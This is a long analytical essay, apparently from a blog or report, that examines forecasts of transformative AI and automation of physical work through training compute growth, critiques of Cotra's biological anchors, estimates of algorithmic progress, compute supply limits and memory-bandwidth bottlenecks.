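OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, and estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok-3, the largest training runs therefore grew by a factor of at least 300 in under five years, or a factor of about 3.4 per year.

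Growth since then is harder to follow. Estimates of training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is less than for Grok-3, because OpenAI got much of the improvement from other sources, such as letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Developers don't publish training compute for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders have to infer it from the developers' chips and spending. Epoch AI extrapolated from the earlier trend that there would be about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

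The indirect evidence still suggests that training compute is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the largest training runs had kept pace, they would have grown about sevenfold between Grok-3 and October 2026. They may well have grown less, since companies also need those sites to serve customers and run experiments.

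Investment has grown faster than Cotra or the superforecasters expected, at least for whole companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Cotra, however, forecast spending on single training runs, which take only part of such budgets. By one estimate, GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, or about 6% of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2024. If Anthropic put the same share of its current annual spending into one run, the run would cost a little over $2 billion. Cotra's curve gives just under $2 billion for late 2026. Her forecast for 2025 was probably too high and her growth rate too low, and the two errors have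 roughly cancelled.

Repeating the rough calculation with measured growth rates and the same compute requirement moves the date from 2049 to 2031. This version starts from Grok-3's 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 and assumes that algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020. Grok-3 then counts as about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2020 standards, 6.6 orders of magnitude short of the required 10³⁵. If compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, developers gain slightly more than one order of magnitude a year and close the gap in 2031.

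### One wrong input or a wrong method

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Cotra's inputs with Epoch's measurements. Her assumptions about spending and chip prices were close to accurate. Alexander attributes her error mostly to algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She also made a smaller error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs. In the comparison, her assumptions implied that compute and algorithms together would grow 3.6-fold a year, but they grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap.

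Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress because researchers find it easier to improve performance on a narrow task with a clear score than to improve general ability. This reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

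Alexander's diagnosis is a little too simple, however. He says that a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's, moves AGI to 2030 when given Epoch's numbers. In Crox's recalculation, the faster growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from about 2040 only as far as late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a guess that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cuts the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* points out that when Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

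Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had previously imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the automated researchers could then speed up everything else. This is reasonable for forecasting when the world will start to change quickly, but the ten-year reduction in her forecast wasn't based on new evidence about robots.

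Other critics think the method was wrong from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued soon after the report appeared that biological quantities are no use for estimating how much compute an artificial system needs. He also expected a change of method that couldn't be described as a steady gain in efficiency, just as no amount of money could have bought an airliner in 1900. He thought AI would come sooner than 2050, because if current methods were going to take that long, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find them. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, reports that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

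Alexander replies that no such change of method has happened. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger data centres and measurable efficiency gains, as Cotra assumed. He also defends her odd collection of anchors, arguing that the extreme ones cancel out and that using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the result. But he says Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before 2050 one way or another.

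Critics on Yudkowsky's side answer that relying on errors to cancel is the problem. When someone multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly offset one another and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. This works for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country, because anyone can make a sane guess at each input, but it fails if one input has no connection to the answer. These critics see no reason why the computation inside ancient worms should be connected to the answer, and they say that averaging that number with others hides the fault. They add that models which reason for longer before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they improved a lot without the hundredfold increase in training compute that separated earlier GPT generations. Defenders of the report reply that long reasoning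 soon takes a great deal of compute, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training.

Both sides judge the report against newer forecasts, because the event itself hasn't happened. Alexander says that the anchors match how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go", which is weak support for a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP. Six years of data show that one of Cotra's growth rates was badly wrong. Her compute requirement remains largely untested, though its lowest values become less likely each time a larger model falls short. The critics are right that her estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude. But anyone who argues for a long timeline from compute also needs an estimate of the requirement, and so far nobody has a better way to get one for physical work.

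Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defends the method more modestly. His Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats it as a way to set limits on plausible dates. Training one enormous model with known algorithms is a brute-force route, and researchers may find another that needs less compute. Read this way, the report is evidence against very long timelines.

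*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and one by Epoch kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. The newer model from the AI Futures Project changes how the requirement is set, which is the part Yudkowsky disliked most. It uses the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which people can measure every few months. For physical work this may be a step backwards, since Cotra based her requirement on the human brain, which includes the regions that control the hands.

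### How long compute can keep growing

A forecast of 2031 assumes that growth continues at its recent pace for several more years, which will be hard for spending to do. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling every year from its current $40 billion, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029, about 8% of the US economy. No company can spend that much unless AI is already earning money on the same scale, and in that case AI would be doing a large part of the world's cognitive work.

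In the long run, the supply of chips limits how fast AI developers' compute can grow. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than spending by Anthropic or OpenAI. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew 3.5 times a year while the supply grew 2.5 times, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about four years. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other companies want chips too.

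Serving customers also takes hardware that could be used for training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better use of the hardware makes up for some of the shortage. Over a year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Developers still have to decide whether to use a new cluster to serve paying customers now or to train the next model.

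Electrical power limits where developers can put the chips. A site with 100,000 AI chips draws very roughly 150 megawatts, allowing 1.5 kilowatts per chip for the chip itself, networking and cooling. The computing capacity of the largest site has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Even if chips did 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, the power needed would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The largest site would then go from 150 megawatts to 10 gigawatts in five years, which is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which reduces the load on any one grid but not the total power needed.

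Long lead times make a compute shortfall harder to fix quickly. Each AI chip needs stacks of fast memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all of it. Memory factories, chip factories and large power plants all take years to build, so a company that decides in 2027 that it needs far more memory, chips or power may not get it before 2030. Shortages hadn't stopped growth by autumn 2026, though. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI, because the newer chips are also more powerful.

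A slowdown around 2030 is therefore quite likely, and it is the strongest compute-supply argument for long timelines. The delay it causes depends on the remaining shortfall. In the table, "recent pace" means the measured 10.7-fold growth. "Spending flat" assumes that growth comes only from better chips and algorithms, with compute per dollar rising 1.4-fold and algorithms improving threefold each year. "Both slow" keeps the same rate of chip improvement but cuts algorithmic progress to Cotra's 30% a year, which could happen because researchers need compute to test new methods.

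| Shortfall left when growth slows | Recent pace | Spending flat | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| A million | 6 years | 10 years | 23 years |
| Ten billion | 10 years | 16 years | 38 years |

In these calculations, flat spending alone produces a wait of less than 20 years, even if developers are short of compute by a factor of ten billion. A longer wait also requires algorithmic progress to slow, and even then the shortfall has to be a factor of at least about 160,000. Someone who expects a lack of compute to delay the automation of physical work until the 2060s is therefore making a strong claim about algorithms, even if it is unstated.

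## How quickly better algorithms reduce the compute required

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance, finding the least training compute that reached it in successive years, and taking the ratio. The standard early example uses the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this fall as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

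Such a ratio can leave out the compute needed to run a model, as a more recent pair of models shows. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two of Alibaba's Qwen language models, released about 7.5 months apart. The later one took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth as much as the earlier one, and scored higher. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months is 10^(12/7.5), or about 40-fold a year. But the later model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run, and some of the compute saved in training has moved to inference. That shift doesn't explain the whole saving, because the two models performed about equally well without the final training that taught them to follow instructions or reason.

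### Estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard collections of text. Too few of these models performed equally well for a direct comparison, so the researchers fitted an equation. It starts from a scaling law in which error depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and it lets each parameter and token count for more every year:

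error = A / (N × p)^α + B / (D × q)^β.

Here p and q grow exponentially with the year, at rates estimated from the data. By this estimate, the compute required halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to three. Extrapolated over nine years, this comes to a reduction of about 22,000-fold, although no comparison within the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction.

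A single set of texts can't track progress for long, because good models all end up close to the maximum score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models built by the same recipe at different sizes. They had only 12, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The newest Llama generation alone gives 20 and the older two give 5 and 4. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

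MIRI's estimate uses simpler mathematics. For each of several scores on a combined index of tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with record-low training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. The post's forecast for the following year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

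*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms cut the compute required about fourfold a year. Anson Ho, a lead author of both statistical estimates, now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

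### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figure is so much higher partly because it measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others match what somebody has already achieved. Imitators know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation also can't give a small model an ability that no larger model has. Catch-up rates can therefore help estimate how soon a small company could copy a working robot model, but they are too high for forecasting when the first one will arrive.

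These estimates are also sensitive to single models. MIRI estimates a twofold reduction a year at one score and about 30,000-fold at another. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction repeated every month for a year, it would come to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The calculation would give the same result if the first model had used more compute than it needed and no one had improved the algorithms. One critic suspected that two such models explained MIRI's result, but removing them left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average only to 44-fold. The critic conceded this but still argued that newer models score well partly because developers tune them to the tests. The two sides' forecasts for the following year were closer than their argument suggested. For one particular score, one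 side expected a 20-fold reduction and the other about 13-fold.

Even with a fixed method of estimation, the rate depends on the level of performance the researcher picks. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute image classifiers needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute for 88% halved about every three weeks. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the improvement counts as algorithmic. This makes it risky to apply any of these rates to a robot skill that older methods couldn't learn at all.

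Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a deeper problem, which is that companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms use less data because they can win without more, models trained on little data will look surprisingly good. The fitted equation will then understate the value of data and overstate how much of the improvement came with the passage of time. There is some sign of this in Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation, where the exponent for data (β) is about 0.04, whereas experiments with fixed algorithms give about 0.37. The estimated growth rate has β in its denominator, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce estimated progress from threefold a year to about 13% a year.

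That correction is very uncertain. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, the bias is reversed and true progress is faster than the estimate. Whitfill's simulations, which assume a true growth rate of 45% a year, give estimates from 16.5% to 93% with moderate positive or negative correlations. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data.

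### How much of the progress is better data

None of the three estimates separates better algorithms from better training data, and data may account for most of the gain, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). But he also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, for example in training by trial and error.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and data set, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Replacing the oldest data set with the newest cut the compute required 12-fold, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the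 two reductions.

Testing on small models probably exaggerates the value of clean data, because they have little capacity to spare for bad text. The experiment also doesn't measure what Patel and Han consider the main contribution of model research, which was to make very large training runs possible without breakdowns. Their result still matters for physical work, because most of the newer data sets are better selections from the same enormous archive of web pages, and robotics has no comparable archive. A large part of the progress in language models may therefore have no equivalent in robotics until somebody records the data.

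### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute individual improvements save by removing them one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced it only 7.9-fold at this small scale.

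They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Error falls as a power of compute in both, but faster in the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of error and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute required by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla, a 2022 finding that developers should increase training data as fast as parameters. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total improvement from 2012 to 2023, which was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

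On this account, most of the apparently steady progress came from a few ideas whose benefits grew with compute budgets. At a fixed small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train ever larger modern "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

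However, the experiments were small, with the largest transformer having 29 million parameters, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The study also ends before the recent gains from reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues have good evidence that some important gains depend on scale, but the 88% figure is not very reliable.

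### What the rates imply for a long timeline

The rough calculation that put the date for transformative AI at 2031 assumed a threefold gain from algorithms each year. The table repeats the calculation with other rates of algorithmic gain, but keeps Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP and 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute. It leaves out MIRI's figures because they measure catch-up.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Date |
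|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's ninefold correction | 1.13-fold | 2039 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 2035 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2033 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2031 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2028 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2027 |

The dates are reliable only if the compute requirement is right, and it may be far too low for physical work. But they differ by only 12 years, even though the estimates of algorithmic progress behind them range from almost none to tenfold a year. If compute keeps growing, slow algorithmic progress alone isn't enough to delay the date to the 2060s.

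The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale matters much more if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. The real dependence is probably weaker, but to the extent that it exists, a halt in spending growth would also slow algorithmic progress. That makes the slowest of the earlier scenarios, a wait of up to 38 years, more plausible than if the two inputs were independent.

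A compute shortage could also delay the discovery of a missing algorithm, which strengthens the case for long timelines. Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea that works very well in a large model may look mediocre in a small one, so a laboratory without enough compute could try the right idea and drop it. But more compute would then ease the shortages of both compute and algorithms, which weakens the case, because a forecaster who treats them as separate obstacles counts some of the difficulty twice.

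### Whether AI can speed up the search

AI systems might also find better algorithms faster than people do. Economists describe the possible feedback with a number r, where each doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement lets the AI researchers produce a larger one, and fades if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Most assume that efficiency has been improving threefold a year, and r would be higher if the true rate were faster. But some of the gains attributed to research may have come from more training compute, and correcting for that would lower r.

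The main objection to a rapid acceleration is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, says that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason in 2019 would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it. A forum commenter replying to *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* claims that most past innovations wouldn't have happened if computing had stayed at its old price, however clever the researchers were, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error.

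AI companies report that AI already writes most of their code, but this is weak evidence about the speed of discovery. If compute limits the number of large experiments, a laboratory that writes code ten times as fast won't run ten times as many of them on the same cluster. It may choose experiments better and will waste less time on bugs, but neither gain follows from the share of code that AI writes.

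Automated researchers may find data easier to improve. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data came from trying different selections and measuring which produced the better model. An AI system could run such tests around the clock, and many of them need only small models. If most past progress came from data, automating this work could speed up progress considerably. Ho considers it a serious possibility that better practice environments for AI training could drive fast progress without much more training compute. He still thinks compute will probably be a strong constraint, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year at about 15%.

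Another objection to fast automation is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the acceleration without stopping it. This conclusion doesn't answer the objection about compute for experiments. The length of the delay also matters most for physical jobs, where someone has to collect many of the examples in workshops and houses.

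### How little of this concerns robots

Nearly all of these measurements come from language models, and a few come from image classifiers. The closest to robot control is a 2021 study by Dorner (summarised in Ho et al., 2024) of programs that learn by trial and error to play Atari games and to move simulated bodies. The number of trials they needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. This is about as fast as progress in language models, but it counts simulated trials, which can run quickly and in parallel. A real robot arm has to make each attempt in real time, and it can break things.

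Algorithms in other fields have often improved much more slowly than those for language models. Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that, on moderately large problems, 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware, while many had barely improved. Engineers, for example, use solvers for mixed-integer linear programs to plan production and schedule machines. Better algorithms made these solvers about 50 times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020, or about 23% a year. The estimates for language models don't show whether algorithms for robot control will improve as fast as those for language models or as slowly as these solvers.

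## Memory bandwidth in data centres and on robots

The dates calculated so far are based on counts of arithmetic operations, which leave out the time a chip spends fetching parameters from memory. A large model has far too many parameters to keep next to the arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch them. The more work it does with each parameter it fetches, the less time it wastes on fetching.

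### When a chip waits for data

Engineers call the ratio of operations to bytes moved the arithmetic intensity. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes software for running robot models, uses the standard formula for how it limits speed:

FLOP/s ≤ the smaller of P and B × I.

P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity in FLOP per byte. If I is so low that B × I is smaller than P, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

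Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, peaks at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and moves 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it has to do about 600 FLOP per byte to reach that peak. When a language model answers one user, the chip has to load all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, as *A3C3* (2026) explains. At 8-bit precision, each parameter is one byte and is used for one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 FLOP per byte, which limits the chip to 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 0.3% of its peak.

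Operators get round the memory bandwidth limit by serving many users at once. If 300 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it 300 times, which is about enough to keep an H100 busy. Bandwidth limits training even less, because training processes millions of tokens together and the chip multiplies large blocks of numbers. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that an H100 multiplying two square matrices spends equal time on arithmetic and on moving data when each matrix has about 896 rows and columns. With much smaller matrices, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed.

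Serving more users at once only partly solves the problem, because the model also needs a stored record of each conversation, and the chip can't reuse one user's record for another. The traffic from these records grows with the length of the conversation, and *AI+HW 2035* (2026) gives it as one reason why inference is still "largely memory bound". Models that reason at length before they answer add to this traffic.

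Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 systems, from 2022, do about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as its eight-chip V100 systems, from 2017, but have only 3.7 times the memory bandwidth, according to specifications listed by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

### Dettmers's argument from physical limits

Tim Dettmers, who in 2015 put the brain's computing power at 10²¹ FLOP/s or more, thinks that the difficulty of moving data will soon end most progress in AI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that useful computation always has to gather information from far apart and then transform it locally. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for the local arithmetic. Gathering the data becomes relatively more demanding because, in his account, the resources it needs rise with the square of the distance.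 For example, all levels of cache, the small stores on a chip that hold data it will soon need, use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because they are farther from the arithmetic units. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of arithmetic on one chip, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

His next premise is that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. AI could get those resources for years because chips were improving exponentially too. Dettmers thinks this exponential chip improvement stopped in about 2018, when performance per dollar reached its maximum. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacks of memory chips beside the processor) and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets a chip move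 four times as many numbers over the same connection, but leaves little to cut. He expects the gains from better design of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each further improvement in AI would then cost exponentially more money, so he expects scaling to last one or two more years.

Dettmers also objects that people who expect AGI within a few years usually leave physical work out of the definition, although it makes up the largest part of the economy. He doesn't expect robots to take over the physical work that people still do. Specialised machines already run some factories without people, he argues, and most of the tasks that robots still can't do, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth automating. He would also rather spend two minutes unloading his dishwasher than own a robot that does it.

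He is right that a forecast about software doesn't cover bricklaying. But sleeves and dishwashers are a poor sample of the physical work that remains outside factories. Builders, electricians and care workers earn a large share of all wages, and a machine that did their jobs for less would be worth a great deal. Physical work can't be the largest part of the economy if hardly any of what remains is worth automating.

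### Fu's reply and the evidence since

Dan Fu leads the team that writes low-level software for AI chips at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so has an interest in the answer. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply to Dettmers's essay, which had appeared a week earlier. State-of-the-art training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% utilisation, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together, and training with 4-bit numbers, could recover much of the loss. He adds that existing models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and have yet to make full use of clusters with 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

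Higher utilisation would increase the useful compute for training, but only modestly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a utilisation above 40%. With 64 chips, exchanging data uses up about 10% to 15% of capacity. If the developer divides the model's layers among four groups of chips, the groups lose another 15% to 25% waiting for one another. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning the work to machines at random can make a run two to three times slower. Going from 20% to 40% utilisation would double the useful compute, but training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, so the doubling equals only about six months of growth. Even going from 20% to perfect utilisation would equal only about 15 months. These gains can be made only once, so they don't count against Dettmers's claim that such gains run out.

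The low utilisation of inference supports Dettmers at least as much as it supports Fu. The H100 with a single user reached 0.3% because it spent most of its time fetching data from memory, so faster arithmetic would not have helped. Software can help only by moving fewer bytes or doing more computation with each one. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip fetches the large model's parameters once for several tokens. Such methods work, but a utilisation of 5% doesn't mean that a twentyfold improvement is available.

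Fu's point about the lag is stronger. Grok-3, from February 2025, ran on about 100,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia had announced in 2022. A cluster of 400,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation, can do roughly ten times as much arithmetic as Grok-3's cluster, and OpenAI was already planning one of that size in Texas when Dettmers wrote. Models would therefore have kept getting larger for a while even if no one had designed another chip. This is compatible with Dettmers's estimate of one or two more years of scaling, so he and Fu disagree mainly about what happens afterwards.

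The evidence so far is against the claim that chips no longer improve. Nvidia's V100 already had HBM and 16-bit arithmetic in 2017, so their introduction can't explain progress after 2018. The price of compute has also kept falling, about as fast as Cotra assumed. Memory bandwidth has risen from 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) on the H100 to 8 TB/s on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia has announced about 22 TB/s for the next generation, Rubin. That is about 60% growth a year from 2022 to 2026, although each chip also costs more. Dettmers treats better HBM and packaging as minor exceptions, but if moving data is the bottleneck, as he argues, faster memory matters more than any other improvement.

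Hardware researchers agree with him about the problem but expect to be able to reduce it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls inference "a crisis" and proposes four remedies: flash memory with ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth, processing close to the memory, stacking memory and logic vertically, and faster links between chips. These are research proposals, and some may never become products.

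Dettmers thought in December 2025 that models might be starting to plateau with Google's Gemini. Five months later, METR's measurement of Mythos nearly matched what experts had expected for the end of 2026. This is evidence against a plateau in coding ability, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale. Dettmers's deadline for the end of scaling also hasn't passed.

The two men disagree less about whether AI is useful. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), on which both appeared in January, describes them as urging people to use AI agents. Dettmers had just disclosed that an AI model wrote more than 95% of his essay's text from remarks he had dictated. Fu said that agents had become good enough to help write the low-level programs that control AI chips. If he is right, agents should make it cheaper to raise utilisation.

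Dettmers's premise about algorithms matters more for a long timeline than his premise about chips. Suppose chips stop improving, spending stays flat and developers still need a million times more compute than they have. Algorithms would close the gap in about 13 years if they kept improving threefold a year, but would take 53 years at the 30% a year that Cotra assumed. Dettmers's argument requires something like the slower rate. He claims that the transformer is close to physically optimal, mostly on the grounds that related ideas bring diminishing returns. Most measurements of algorithmic progress are well above 30% a year, but much of that progress came from better data, so the transformer could be nearly optimal and the compute needed to train models could still fall a lot.

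### Moving data between chips in large training runs

A training run on many chips has to move data between chips as well as within each one. Developers can give each chip different examples, different layers, or different slices of the same matrix. All three methods split the work into smaller pieces, which lowers the arithmetic intensity on each chip and increases the traffic between chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated runs of this kind, assuming a developer wants to finish in three months. With H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The figure for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed increased more than connection speed from the A100 to the H100.

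A developer who accepts poor utilisation can scale training further by buying more chips, but only up to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains this limit with an example. A model with 400 trillion parameters needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. If training updates the parameters every four million tokens, it takes two billion steps, leaving about 4 milliseconds per step in a three-month run. In each step, data pass forward and back through 120 layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. These 480 multiplications have to run one after another, and at a minimum of 9 microseconds each, they take about 4.3 milliseconds. More chips wouldn't help, because the delay comes from starting each multiplication and passing on the result.

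Using more tokens in each step would reduce the number of steps, but beyond the critical batch size, additional tokens contribute much less. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that a run at the critical batch size needs twice as many tokens to reach the same error as a run with very small batches. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how fast the critical batch size grows as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume slow growth, which puts the drop in utilisation at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gets 3 × 10³⁰ with a faster rate that other researchers measured in 2024, and the paper gets 3 × 10³³ with the most favourable published rate. The threshold is therefore uncertain by about five orders of magnitude, mostly because the growth rate is uncertain.

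Better hardware moves the threshold by less. If the fast link that connects eight H100s could connect any number of them, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If all delays were also ten times shorter, it would rise to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers can shorten them that much. Nvidia has since built Blackwell racks that connect 72 chips with such a link.

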